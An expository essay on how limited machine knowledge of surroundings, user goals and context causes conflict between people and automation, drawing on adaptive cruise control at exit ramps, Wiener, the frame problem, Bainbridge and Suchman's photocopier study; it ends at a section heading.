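# Limited machine knowledge of surroundings, human goals and context as a source of conflict between people and machines

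## What a machine knows and how missing knowledge leads to conflict

Automation is a device or program that carries out, without step-by-step direction, a task that a person could do. Examples include thermostats, autopilots, cruise control in cars and software agents that book flights. Such a machine acts on a model of the world, which consists of its measurements, stored facts and assumptions. What a machine "knows" is shorthand for what that model contains. A thermostat's model contains little more than one temperature reading and one dial setting.

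Every model of this kind leaves things out, mostly without harm. A thermostat works well enough with no record of who is in the room. Sometimes, though, a machine's model of the world differs from the facts that matter, and that difference is a knowledge gap. The gap may concern the machine's surroundings, its users' goals, or context, meaning the circumstances (history, roles, norms, reasons) that determine what an event or instruction means in a given situation. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, found such gaps in control rooms and cockpits before they found them in family cars, but a car is an easier example to start with.

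### The exit ramp

Ordinary cruise control holds a speed the driver chooses. Adaptive cruise control also uses a radar or laser at the front of the car to slow down behind slower vehicles. In *Cautious Cars, Cranky Kitchens, Demanding Devices*, a talk at Berkeley in March 2006, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman described a friend, Jim, who had been using the system for quite a while on a crowded highway near San Diego. Traffic was slow, so Jim's car was too. When he moved to the right lane and took his exit, the lane ahead was empty, and the car accelerated toward highway speed.

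This anecdote is second-hand and includes no speeds, but carmakers have described the same behavior. The owner's manual for the 2007 Cadillac STS (on ManualsOnline as *2007 sts*) includes a warning that the system may lose track of the vehicle ahead and accelerate to the set speed on an exit ramp, and that the driver "could be startled by this acceleration and even lose control."

Some numbers, purely illustrative, show why. Let the set speed be 110 km/h, the traffic 60 km/h, and the ramp safe at 50 km/h. The international standard for these systems, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), requires an active system to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead or to hold the set speed, "whichever speed is lower." Put as a formula:

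speed = the lower of (set speed, speed that keeps the following distance)

In the queue, the formula gives the lower of 110 and 60, which is 60. With a typical time gap of 1.8 seconds, the car stays 30 meters behind the next one. On the ramp there is no car ahead, so the formula has no following speed to use and gives 110. The machine followed its rule exactly in both cases, but the rule does not take the safe speed of 50 into account.

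The earlier edition of the standard, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2010), caps automatic acceleration at 2.0 meters per second squared. At that rate, the car goes from 60 to 74 km/h in two seconds and reaches 110 km/h after about seven seconds and 164 meters. The sideways grip needed in a bend grows with the square of the speed, so the ramp requires 2.2 times as much grip at 74 km/h as at 50, and nearly five times as much at 110. If 50 km/h is already the comfortable limit, ordinary tires cannot supply the grip needed at 110.

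### Three gaps and their causes

The most obvious gap is in the machine's knowledge of its surroundings. The lane had become a curved ramp, but the machine's model still represented a highway. ISO intends adaptive cruise control for highways, but the inputs it lists are the distance to vehicles ahead, the car's own motion and the driver's commands, none of which indicates that the highway has ended.

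The machine also had no information about Jim's goal. He wanted to leave the highway and slow down, but the machine's only record of his wishes was the set speed of 110. ISO defines the set speed as the maximum the driver desires, yet the rule makes it a target whenever the lane is clear.

The gap in context is less obvious. Only traffic had kept the car slow, but it lasted so long that Jim forgot the setting of 110, which had meant "as fast as this road allows once it clears." An empty lane can mean either that the jam has cleared or that the driver has left it by a ramp, and the radar reading is the same in both cases.

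*Different Types of Conflicting Knowledge in AmI Environments* (2014) makes similar distinctions for ambient intelligence, meaning rooms and buildings full of sensors and software agents. It separates conflicts over context, background knowledge, goals and actions, and it counts clashing goals as a goal conflict only when the agents' models of the world are compatible. Jim's case would not qualify, because his model included a ramp and the machine's did not. The restriction is useful because it keeps people from mistaking a problem that a better map would fix for a clash of goals. The goals gap would remain even with a perfect map, because the machine would have had no way to tell that Jim meant to turn off until the car did.

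These gaps have three possible causes. One is that no sensor registers the missing fact. A radar that measures the distance to other vehicles does not detect the curve of an empty ramp, and nothing in the car registered Jim's plan to go home.

Sometimes a sensor registers a fact that the machine's model does not include. If Jim signaled for the exit, the car's wiring carried that signal to the lamps, but the speed rule has no term for a turn signal. ISO does not even require the system to respond to stationary objects, so the sensor could receive a clear echo from a truck standing at the foot of the ramp without the system changing the car's speed.

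Sometimes the model contains information that was once true but no longer is. The 110 correctly recorded what Jim wanted when he entered it, but nothing in the rule makes such a record expire.

It is useful to identify why a machine lacks a fact, because each cause needs a different repair. If no sensor registers the fact, the machine needs a new sensor or a map. If the model has no place for the fact, the rule needs to change, and adding sensors would waste money. If the fact is out of date, the machine needs a way to recheck it or let it expire.

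### From gap to conflict

Driving with cruise control is a joint activity, meaning that two or more parties must coordinate their actions to succeed. Jim steered and the machine set the speed, but the right speed depended on where he steered.

The machine also had authority, meaning it could act without a person's approval or against a person's input. Adaptive cruise control switches from following to accelerating without the driver's approval. Norman's *There's an Automobile in HCI's Future*, a 2005 column in the magazine *Interactions*, observed that other equipment already went further: modern brakes responded to the designer's idea of what the driver intended rather than to what the driver did.

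Drivers can override cruise control, but speeding up is easier than slowing down. Under the 2010 standard, the engine responds to whichever power demand is larger, the driver's or the system's. The driver can therefore always speed up by pressing the accelerator, but taking a foot off it does nothing while the system's demand is larger. Jim had to brake or cancel cruise control to slow down on the ramp.

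A machine can have a knowledge gap for years without consequence. The gap leads to conflict when the machine has the authority to act on its faulty model while a person acts on a better one. Conflict here means that the person and the machine act toward outcomes that cannot both happen. *Justification Based Reasoning in Dynamic Conflict Resolution* (2019), a paper on road traffic, formally defines conflict between two agents as a situation in which each would achieve its goals if the other did as it asked, but no course of action achieves both sets of goals. Jim gets what he wants if the controller settles at 50, and the controller reaches its target if Jim leaves the brake alone, but the car cannot travel at both speeds.

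Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, uses "conflict" more widely, for any difference between person and machine in observation, interpretation or action. Typically, Wen writes, different observations lead to different interpretations, which lead to opposed actions. Wen also allows for conflicts that begin at interpretation, like the one on the ramp. Jim and the radar both detected an empty lane, but only Jim had reason to conclude that the car should slow down.

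A breakdown is a loss of coordination, with or without opposed actions. Norman's talk describes a design that could cause one. In the cars he described, touching the brake stopped the cruise control from working, but a dashboard light stayed on because it showed only that the driver had armed the system. A driver who trusts the light may wait for the idle cruise control to slow the car, so that neither brakes even though their actions are not opposed.

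### Neither a broken part nor simply a forgetful driver

On the ramp, the radar correctly detected an empty lane and the engine correctly delivered more power, so the problem was a gap in the system's knowledge rather than a component failure. The difference matters in practice because the 2010 standard requires the system to notify the driver when a part fails or when the system switches itself off. An empty lane meets neither condition, so the car accelerates without an alarm.

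Analysts can miss the case for the same reason. Wen measures a conflict of observation by subtracting the person's reading of some quantity, such as speed, from the machine's. Each reading equals the normal value plus whatever has corrupted it, so the normal value cancels:

difference in observation = sensor fault + cyberattack − human error − sabotage

In the ramp example, neither Jim nor the machine misread anything, so all four terms are zero and the equation gives no conflict. Yet their target speeds differ by 60 km/h. Wen's stated purpose is to distinguish human-machine conflict from the analysis of faults, and Wen's allowance for conflicts of interpretation leaves room for the ramp example. But Wen's list of common causes (faults, attacks, errors, sabotage) does not include a sensor that works correctly but supplies data to a model that is too limited.

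Jim's forgetting is a person's ignorance of the machine, whereas a knowledge gap is something missing from the machine's model. The two interact badly. Only Jim knew that this was a ramp, and he could have made up for the gap at any moment by canceling, but to do that he had to remember that the machine was on and what it would do next.

Slow traffic makes this hard to remember. The car travels at the lower of its set speed and the speed of the traffic ahead, so when that traffic is doing 60, set speeds of 60, 80 and 110 all produce the same motion. Even after an hour, the driver can't feel which one is set. The 2010 standard requires a display of whether the system is active and at what set speed, which is more than Norman found on the dashboards of 2006. It only recommends a signal that the system has detected a vehicle ahead, although that signal going out would be the best clue that the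 car is about to speed up.

This kind of confusion is common enough to appear in small surveys. *Driver usage and understanding of adaptive cruise control* (Larsson, 2012) surveyed 130 users and found that the longer people drove with the system, the more aware they became of its limitations. In a 2010 conference paper, Larsson reported that 31 respondents described mode errors, in which a person acts as if the machine were in a different setting. One respondent had not realized at first that the car's cruise control was adaptive. These reports rely on drivers' recollections, and drivers could not report errors they never noticed, so the count may well be low.

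People also have little time to correct the problem. Norman's *The Human Side of Automation* (2014) estimates that drivers have one to two seconds to react, while pilots have several minutes in many emergencies. In the worked case, the car accelerates from 60 to 74 in two seconds.

### The engineers' reply

When Norman told Jim's story to engineers from several car companies, they gave much the same answer. They said the driver should have switched the system off before the exit, and that navigation data would soon fix the problem anyway.

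The manuals make the driver responsible for turning the system off. The Cadillac manual tells drivers to disengage it before entering an exit ramp, and fifteen years later Mopar's *CRUISE CONTROL SYSTEMS*, for the 2022 Wagoneer, still tells them to switch it off when entering a turn lane or a highway off-ramp. So the makers knew about the problem and relied on drivers to remember it instead of fixing it. Norman replied that Jim forgot, as everybody does, and that engineers have to design for real people. Larsson's finding that experience teaches drivers the system's limits gives the engineers some support. But Norman has the stronger argument here, because knowing that cruise control cannot handle ramps doesn't help a driver who has forgotten that it is on, and the mode errors suggest that plenty of drivers do lose track.

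The engineers' promise about navigation deserves more credit. They argued that cars with adaptive cruise control also came with navigation, so the car would register the exit and slow down. Norman replied that navigation systems do not always place the car on the exit, and that things will always happen that designers did not expect.

Both sides have since turned out partly right. Tesla's *Traffic-Aware Cruise Control* explains to owners that the system begins to slow the car if the driver signals toward an off-ramp from the nearest lane within 50 meters of an exit, on the assumption that the driver is leaving. On the ramp, it may lower the set speed in steps, to as little as 40 km/h, to match the speeds of other Teslas there. Afterward the set speed can revert. This addresses all three gaps in Jim's case. Recorded speeds substitute for knowledge of the ramp, the turn signal substitutes for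 knowledge of the goal, and the old setting no longer applies everywhere. At 60 km/h, 50 meters gives three seconds' notice, which would have been enough for Jim. But the turn signal is only evidence of a goal, and if the driver stays on the highway, the car has slowed unnecessarily. Tesla also warns that the car may not slow on the ramp at all where data are insufficient.

Exits are still difficult for systems that also steer. Tesla users quoted in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) described a car that moved into a newly opened left-turn lane "for no reason at all," and automation that cut out near off-ramps where the lane diverged. After a near-accident at a freeway exit, one driver left the automation off for the rest of a 30-minute trip. These accounts show that such problems occur, but not how often.

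Kia's *Navigation-based Smart Cruise Control limitations*, from a 2027 manual, gives the fullest list of what can go wrong. It includes maps that differ from the road, satellite signals lost in tunnels, roadworks, interference from phone software such as Apple CarPlay, and elevated or parallel roads where the system cannot determine which one the car is on. Another problem arises when the driver has not entered a destination, which is common on the way home. The function that slows the car for bends then uses the curves of the main road, and may keep using them for a while after the car has left it.

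## Early warnings about machines that take the world literally, 1950 to 1983

A list of limitations like Kia's can never be complete, because someone can always think of another road on which the system would go wrong. Researchers had explained why long before carmakers sold radar cruise control. A designer has to decide in advance what a machine will take into account, and the world always contains things the designer left out. The researchers wrote about checkers programs, logic and chemical plants, and argued mostly from principle rather than from accidents.

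### The purpose put into the machine

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at MIT and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In 1954 he revised *The Human Use of Human Beings*, his 1950 book for general readers. In the revision, he warned that any decision-making machine that cannot learn "will be completely literal-minded." Such a machine cannot tell whether its model of the world fits the world it is in. Wiener compared it to the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*. A father wishes for money and receives it as consolation from a company after his son dies in its factory. The talisman fulfils the wish exactly as worded, but the father had left out everything he took for granted.

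Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people who give a machine an incomplete description of their goal will be disappointed by the result. Ordinarily they would notice the problem and correct it. But correcting it takes information as well as a means of acting, and a machine that works through its data faster than people can follow may finish before they know that anything is wrong. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand up because he has no sense of his body's position. An off switch is similarly useless to someone who doesn't know when to press it. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt in time must first make certain that its goal is what they actually want, and not "a colorful imitation of it."

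Wiener's example was a bottle factory whose program maximizes output. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, unsalable bottles have bankrupted him. The machine is too fast only in comparison with the news from the market. The owner wanted profit, and output was a fair substitute as long as people were buying bottles, much as Jim's set speed of 110 matched what he wanted as long as he stayed on the highway. Wiener feared the same substitution in war, where a machine that had learned from war games might win on points at the cost of national survival.

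Wiener also cited real checkers programs of the time. Some adjusted the weights they gave to pieces, mobility and other factors to fit the record of past games, and after 10 to 20 hours they could beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener used this to dispute the common belief that people must remain in control because nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in. The same programs played the endgame clumsily, a weakness more directly related to gaps in knowledge. They had the position of every piece right, but most applied one strategy at every stage of the game, and piece values that worked well on a full board mattered less on a nearly empty one.

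Wiener did not expect learning to solve the problem. In the book he distinguished constraints, which the designer fixes, from preferences, which a learning machine can change. A learning chess machine whose constraints did not include the rules of chess might turn without notice into a machine for doing something else.

These early warnings rest mostly on reasoning from stories and from one kind of program that played a board game. They don't show how often automation goes wrong, and they apply only where people specify a goal badly and discover the mistake too late. A poorly set thermostat is just a nuisance, because anyone who feels cold can turn the dial.

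### A rule for opening a valve

One response to Wiener is to describe the goal and the facts more completely. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in formal logic and found that even simple actions require an enormous amount of description, a difficulty known as the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with painting and moving an object, and a tank with two valves is another example.

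Suppose a controller has to fill the tank. It closes the drain and then opens the inlet, and its designer has written two rules:

- After "close drain," the drain is closed.
- After "open inlet," the inlet is open.

One would like to conclude that the drain is now closed and the inlet open, so that the tank fills. Only the part about the inlet follows. Neither rule excludes the possibility that opening the inlet opened the drain again. The designer has to add frame axioms, which are rules about what an action does not change:

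- "Open inlet" leaves the drain as it was.
- "Close drain" leaves the inlet as it was.

With M actions and N properties, there are M × N pairs of an action and a property. Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so nearly every pair needs a rule saying so. A hypothetical plant with 50 valves, each of which can open and close, and 200 properties to track has 100 actions and 20,000 pairs. If each action changes one property, the designer writes 100 rules about what changes and 19,900 about what doesn't.

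This list is at least finite, and logicians found ways to shorten it. A program can assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Ordinary logic cannot express that assumption, because it never lets a new fact cancel an old conclusion. But a program that has concluded that the drain will stay closed must withdraw that conclusion if somebody learns that opening the inlet raises the pressure and forces the drain open. Researchers therefore developed logics that allow such withdrawals. Simple versions gave wrong answers in simple cases, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy the technical problem now has several adequate solutions.

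The rule that the inlet is open after "open inlet" is false if the motor has no power, the stem has seized, a maintenance crew has locked the valve, or someone has wired the motor backwards. McCarthy called this the qualification problem in his 1980 paper *Circumscription*. His example was crossing a river by rowboat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right fit for each other. However many conditions a designer writes down, "anyone will still be able to think of additional requirements not yet stated."

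McCarthy's remedy was to give the rule an open-ended exception, so that the inlet opens unless something prevents it. The program assumes that the only obstacles are those its facts imply, so if they imply none, it concludes that the inlet is open. If a technician adds that the stem has seized and that a seized valve does not move, the program drops that conclusion. If nobody adds this, the program keeps treating the inlet as open while the tank stays empty.

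McCarthy acknowledged that the conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account, and that the program has no way to establish that it has. He contrasted real life with the old puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. A solver who proposes using a bridge half a mile upstream is not playing fair, because by convention a puzzle contains only what its text and common sense imply. Someone at a real river who assumes there is no bridge should treat that assumption as a guess.

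Some of McCarthy's colleagues suggested using probabilities instead, so that a program would treat a bridge or a seized stem as unlikely. He answered that people assume the normal situation before they have thought of such possibilities, let alone assigned them probabilities. For the valve, a position sensor would help more than a longer list of conditions because it detects a stuck valve whatever the cause, though the sensor also works only under certain conditions.

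### When a rule applies

In *What Computers Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1972) doubted that giving a machine more facts would help, because it would then have to pick out the ones that mattered. He observed that facts are relevant only to some purpose. The weight of a chess piece never matters to a player, but it may matter to a manufacturer of chess sets. Since any fact could matter to some purpose, a designer must either store them all or leave out some that will turn out to be important.

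Dreyfus's longer example was betting on horses. He conceded that a program given each horse's age, jockey, past performance and competition might do better than an average human handicapper. But a horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. Human handicappers often don't know such things either, but he argued that they, unlike the program, recognize the importance of such a fact when they come across it.

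Dreyfus cited another philosopher, Charles Taylor, to argue that a designer who stored facts about allergies and quarrels and labeled the ones that bear on racing would still miss relevant facts. Taylor imagined a jockey whose mother died yesterday. People often do less than their best after a death in the family, but nobody storing that fact would think to label it "horse racing." A broader search, through everything connected with jockeys, men and horses, would turn up irrelevant facts, such as those about centaurs.

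Rules about relevance have the same problem, because something has to determine when they apply. Suppose the tank controller opens the inlet whenever the level is low. During cleaning the level should be low, so the designer adds a "cleaning" switch that suspends filling. Then a technician finishes the job and forgets the switch, and the designer needs a rule for when to ignore it. Each fix is easy, but each depends on a circumstance that another can change, and Dreyfus saw no point at which rules alone would end the series. *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a much later column in Communications of the ACM, connects his argument with expert systems, programs meant to match specialists by following their rules. Even specialists who could state their rules could not explain how they knew when a rule was relevant.

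The computer scientist Drew McDermott replied that people overlook consequences too, just as a program does when it stops reasoning too early. That is a fair answer to anyone who demands perfection, but as the philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out, it leaves open where the program should stop, which the designer of a valve controller needs to know.

Dreyfus drew a much broader conclusion, that digital computers could never fully achieve artificial intelligence. Systems that learn from examples instead of following handwritten rules have made that hard to believe. His argument about relevance is stronger for machines whose designers write the rules in advance, such as ordinary cruise control.

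### What the operator inherits

Industrial plants kept an operator in the control room to deal with whatever the rules left out. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation undermines this arrangement. She observed that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate what they can and leave people "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate." The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of duties and often little support for them.

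Taking over from a machine requires practice. An experienced operator brings a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who spends a long time watching a machine can become a beginner again. Operators also take over mostly when something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual.

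Operators also need current knowledge of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in during an emergency does not have that time. Wiener had worried that people would learn too late that a machine was going wrong, but on Bainbridge's account they may not be able to do much even when they learn in time.

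Watching the machine does not keep that knowledge fresh. Studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Bainbridge wrote that making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, no person can check its decisions as it makes them.

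Automation can also hide the evidence of a fault. Suppose the tank springs a slow leak. The controller opens the inlet further, from 40 percent to 60 and then to 80, so the level display stays steady. The level begins to fall only after the inlet is fully open, when the leak is already large. Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" failure in this way. She recommended that automatic systems fail obviously and monitor unusual movements, such as the inlet's. In 1990, Norman made inadequate feedback of this kind the center of his own diagnosis.

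Bainbridge was reviewing other people's research, and the experiments she cited show that automation does not always leave the operator worse off. Ephrath and Young found that people did better by hand when they had a single thing to control, but better with an autopilot in the more complex setting of a cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots on autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal conditions outside the aircraft, but planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot left them free to think.

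Her argument is strongest against designers who count on the operator to make up for the machine's knowledge gaps at no extra cost. She suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Even then, no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so the qualification problem applies to training as well.

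### Changing the world to fit the machine

Engineers can avoid much of this by keeping the machine's model small and simplifying the world around it. An elevator controller needs to represent little more than floors, doors and buttons, because the shaft fixes the car's path and keeps nearly everything else out. Passengers state their goals by pressing a button. An automatic train on a fenced track, with doors along the platform edge, works the same way. The walls and fences make a real place more like one of McCarthy's puzzles, where it is safe to assume that nothing exists beyond what the puzzle mentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the early successes of artificial intelligence also came in narrow domains, such as chess and "microworlds" whose designers knew all the potentially relevant facts beforehand.

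An elevator can also stop when something goes wrong, which is usually an annoyance rather than a disaster, while an aircraft in the air has to stay stable until somebody works out the problem. Bainbridge advised shutting a process down automatically wherever that is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she wrote, only a reliable automatic response will do. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concluded, they should not build the process.

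Restricting a machine's surroundings means that someone must build and maintain them, and the machine can work only there. Wiener noticed a similar limit on farms, where the distances, the variety of crops and the weather partly protected laborers from automation, but large plantations were already coming to depend on cotton-picking machinery.

People have to fit the machine too. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, describe a machine formally as a set of inputs, a set of outputs, a set of internal states and two rules:

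next state = λ(current state, input)

next output = δ(current state, input)

The machine works properly only if the user supplies an input it can recognize. An elevator passenger can ask for the sixth floor but not for wherever the meeting has moved to. This limitation is a minor inconvenience in an elevator, but it can be a greater burden in an operating room. Hollnagel and Dekker cite a study of teams adapting to a new system for monitoring patients on heart-lung machines. Before each procedure, technicians had to plug in the cables, label the channels, zero the sensors and call up a particular window just so the team could follow rapid changes in blood pressure.

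Restricting a machine to a simple setting fails when designers assume the restriction instead of building it in. Under its standard, adaptive cruise control is intended for highways, which are fairly simple environments where traffic on each side moves in one direction. But nothing stopped Jim from taking the exit with the system still on.

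## The photocopier study and the limits of guessing a user's plan, 1985 to 1993

In the early 1980s, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) built a help system for a photocopier. They gave it a small model of the world, which seemed suited to a copier because the machine does only a few things and its covers and trays force users to take many of the steps in order. Lucy Suchman, a doctoral student in anthropology who worked alongside them, filmed first-time users. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), she concluded that even in this narrow setting, the few actions a machine could detect were an unreliable guide to what its user was trying to do. Hubert Dreyfus, who had doubted that giving a machine more facts would help it pick out the relevant ones, sat on her thesis committee.

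### A copier that customers found too complicated

Xerox had advertised the copier with a figure in a white lab coat and a promise that users only had to press the green start button. Customers complained that the machine was too complicated. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the 2007 edition of the book that grew out of her thesis, Suchman recalled that customer service managers traveled from Rochester, New York, to PARC to ask for help.

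She began by watching new users in real offices for about 20 hours. They had only written instructions and were visibly confused. She was confused too, so she decided she needed videotape to find out why they were having trouble. She persuaded her colleagues to install one of the copiers at PARC and filmed co-workers trying to use it. These scientists and engineers, who had no experience with this particular machine, also had trouble, so a lack of technical knowledge could not be the explanation.

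Other researchers at PARC meanwhile built the help system, a computer attached to the copier that gave instructions on a video display. Users answered questions about their originals and the copies they wanted. The program used their answers to select a plan for the job, then presented it step by step. The designers assumed that people who follow instructions are following the plan behind them, so the program could treat each action it detected as a step in that plan. It assigned each user a single plan and kept to it until the user changed the answers, whereas later systems weighed several possible goals by probability.

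### Working backward from the last step

Many of Suchman's examples involve making two-sided copies of a bound document, such as a journal. The copier could make two-sided copies only from loose sheets fed through its automatic feeder. The user therefore had to copy the journal one page at a time to make a loose-sheet master, then put the master through the feeder. To reach the glass for the first stage, the user pulled a latch and lifted a large assembly called the Bound Document Aid. It contained a smaller document cover that slid over the page.

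For the first page of the master, the program had six steps:

1. Set the control panel.
2. Tell the user to open the Bound Document Aid.
3. Tell the user to place the original on the glass and slide the document cover over it.
4. Get the copier ready.
5. Tell the user to press Start.
6. Print.

The program started at the bottom of this list, because always starting at the top would have repeated instructions the user had already carried out. If the copier was not printing, the program went to step 5, which required a set panel, an open Aid, a closed cover and a copier that was ready. It checked these conditions in turn and, at the first unmet one, went back to the step that would meet it. Each time a user's action changed the machine's state, the program ran the check again.

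The method worked well for two users who found that their journal was larger than standard paper. They went back, asked for a reduced copy and told the machine to proceed. The Aid was still open and the cover closed, so the program skipped steps 2 and 3 and told them to press Start. One of them had predicted this because the same instruction had appeared the first time. The program had reached the instruction differently this time, but the users had no reason to notice. The program could not detect whether the journal was still on the glass.

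Later the two users finished their master, made two-sided copies and found the pages in the wrong order. When they tried again, the program displayed an instruction to open the Bound Document Aid. They no longer needed it because they now had loose sheets, but their earlier answers still described the original as bound. One of them opened and closed the Aid to fool the machine, saying "Maybe it'll think we're done." This failed, although Suchman noted that doing the same with the smaller document cover would have worked. They then went back to the question of whether the document was bound and answered no. "Not anymore," one of them said. Like Jim's set speed of 110, their original answer was right when they entered it, but the program kept using it after the situation had changed.

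### The loop

Suchman encouraged people to work in pairs. Two people sharing a job have to tell each other what they think is going on, so the tapes recorded their reasoning without her having to ask. She arranged the transcripts in four columns. The table condenses a breakdown that occurs in extracts from at least three of her tapes.

| What users did that the machine could not detect | What users did that it could detect | What the machine displayed | Design rationale |
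|---|---|---|---|
| They read the instruction aloud and decide that the whole Bound Document Aid is the "document cover" | Nothing | Slide the document cover left over the original | The Aid is open, but the cover is not yet closed |
| One remarks that the instruction "said left" | They close the Aid | Pull the latch and open the Aid | Copying a bound document requires an open Aid |
| They conclude that closing the Aid was right | Nothing | The same instruction | The machine's state has not changed |

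The two middle columns hold everything that passed between the users and the machine. The first column holds nearly everything that explains the users' actions, and none of it reached the program. Suchman said the machine's access to the users' actions was like seeing someone's behavior "through a key-hole."

The users had undone step 2 by closing the Aid. The program started at step 6, moved back to step 5, detected that the Aid was not open and returned to the instruction for opening it. The users took this as the next instruction, and as proof that they had closed the right part. One of them had doubts because she had not slid anything to the left. "I just banged it down," she said. If they opened the Aid, the program detected that the cover was still open and displayed the instruction to slide it shut. They responded by closing the Aid again.

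They were also unlucky. Suchman noted that closing the Aid was the only wrong action at that point that would produce any response. A lack of response might have helped them, as it did another pair. When the display told that pair to remove their copies from the output tray, they took their originals out of the feeder instead. Nothing happened for 15 seconds, so they went back to the instruction, studied its picture and found the right tray.

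Both pairs relied on habits of conversation, in which people expect a reply to bear on what they have just said or done. Suchman's users took a new instruction to mean that their last action was correct, and silence to mean that it was incomplete. When they recognized an instruction as a repeat, they thought they should redo the action or correct it. The copier could also repeat an instruction because the user had just undone an earlier step, but Suchman argued that this does not happen between people, so new users did not think of it.

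One pair in the loop decided the copier was about to proceed by itself, and waited. Later they noticed that the instruction was to open the Aid in order to place the document on the glass, and they took this as a hint that their document was in the wrong position, although the machine could not detect its position. Another pair chose "Change task description," hoping for a new instruction, and got the opening questions again. They then chose "Help," which offered help with those questions. Some users escaped by repeating the steps until they noticed the real document cover, and one of them said, "We don't have to close this big thing."

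People often catch such misunderstandings quickly. In a medical interview that Suchman quoted, a doctor asked a patient whether he had ever had palpitations. The patient said no, and added that his feet didn't hurt but sometimes swelled. The doctor realized that the patient had not understood the word, and explained it. A program that could detect only that the patient had answered would have gone on to the next question.

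### Hidden mistakes and false alarms

Suchman used the term "garden path" for a mistake that goes unnoticed when it happens and causes trouble later. Two users wanted four copies of a multi-page document. Earlier copiers required users to place pages on the glass one at a time, but this one needed the whole stack in its feeder. The display showed an instruction to load all of their originals, but the users put in only the first page. The sensor could detect only that something was in the feeder, so the program displayed the instruction to press Start.

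The copier made four copies of page one. "So it made four of the first?" one user asked, and looked at the display. Anyone who knew the machine would have spotted the mistake from her question, but the display showed only that the copies were done, which seemed to confirm what she thought. She took out page one and put in page two. The program still required an empty feeder to finish the job, so the display showed an instruction to remove the original. She replied that she had already moved it. She was waiting for the machine to copy page two, but it would do nothing until she took that page out.

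In a "false alarm," users do the right thing but believe they have made a mistake. A pair who wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document followed the instructions correctly, and a single copy came out, which was the first page of their master. An earlier display had described the two stages, but they had evidently not understood it. "We're supposed to have 5 copies and we only got one," one of them said. The other asked what they should do. The display correctly gave the next step, but they needed to know whether anything had gone wrong. The program had no evidence of a problem, so it offered neither reassurance nor a remedy. Later they waited 11 seconds for the other four copies, then guessed that they had to repeat the procedure five times.

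Coincidence could also make the machine look more perceptive than it was. One user was reading aloud about the Bound Document Aid and had begun to ask where it was when a picture of it appeared. The display had changed because the program had finished setting the control panel.

The three causes of Jim's trouble on the exit ramp also explain the copier's failures. In the garden path, no sensor registered the pages that the user had not yet loaded. In the loop, the machine told the users to close something and a sensor then registered that they had closed the Aid, but the program used only its current state and ignored the order of events. The answer saying that the document was bound was out of date.

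Designers could repair each of these problems. For example, the program could warn anyone who closed the Aid immediately after the instruction to slide the cover. Suchman acknowledged that a check for single pages was easy to imagine, but she saw it as a substitute for hearing what users say, and she expected some versions of the problem to be harder to test for than others. Somebody also has to think of each check in advance, as with each new condition in McCarthy's rule for the rowboat.

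### Unequal access to the situation

Suchman concluded that the user and the machine had very unequal access to the situation. Users relied on the display, the parts in front of them, their partner's remarks and their memory of other copiers. The program had only its plan and a few sensors. The design worked when users did what the designers had predicted. When they did not, misunderstandings that people would have cleared up easily in conversation could stop the job. Suchman also saw an advantage in the program's lack of information about individual circumstances, because the same instructions could serve any user with any document.

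She cited a 1982 dissertation in which Julie Burke compared instructors who helped people assemble a toy water pump face to face, by telephone, on audiotape and in writing. Instructors working face to face began with brief descriptions and watched for signs of trouble. Those on the telephone could not watch, so they listened for the other person to confirm or repeat the instructions. Whether the two people could respond to each other mattered more than whether the instructions were spoken or written.

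If a telephone helper can manage without seeing the pump, the copier's poor view of its users was only part of the problem. The users said aloud most of what such a helper would have needed, including the question about "four of the first," but the copier had no way to take in what they said. Language-model assistants now accept remarks of this kind.

### What the tapes can establish

*On rereading* (Duguid, 2013) called Suchman's book a landmark among challenges to the assumptions of artificial intelligence and cognitive science. The book's evidence is small for that reputation, with fewer than 30 numbered extracts about one photocopier.

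The extracts are strong evidence of how particular breakdowns happened. Anyone can follow the program's six steps, compare them with what the users did and see why the loop occurred. The designers intended the machine to be self-explanatory, and a few cases are also enough to show that it was not.

The tapes cannot show how common such breakdowns were in ordinary office copying. Suchman chose tasks that had already given new users trouble, and she chose beginners because practiced users no longer show the work that goes into understanding a machine. Some users did finish their jobs, but she did not set out to compare the help system with a paper manual, so her study does not show whether the system was an improvement.

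The book's examples come from a laboratory, as Rooksby pointed out in *Wild in the laboratory*, though people sometimes cite it as a field study. Suchman later described the work as "a kind of uncontrolled laboratory inquiry," better suited to showing how people follow instructions than how they use copiers at work. She set the tasks and then left people alone, and she did not sort their actions into categories chosen beforehand. In *Can plans and situated actions be replicated?*, Rooksby (2014) discussed a repetition of one of the book's studies, but warned that the book was never the kind of scientific text people usually mean when they call for more replication.

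### The argument over plans

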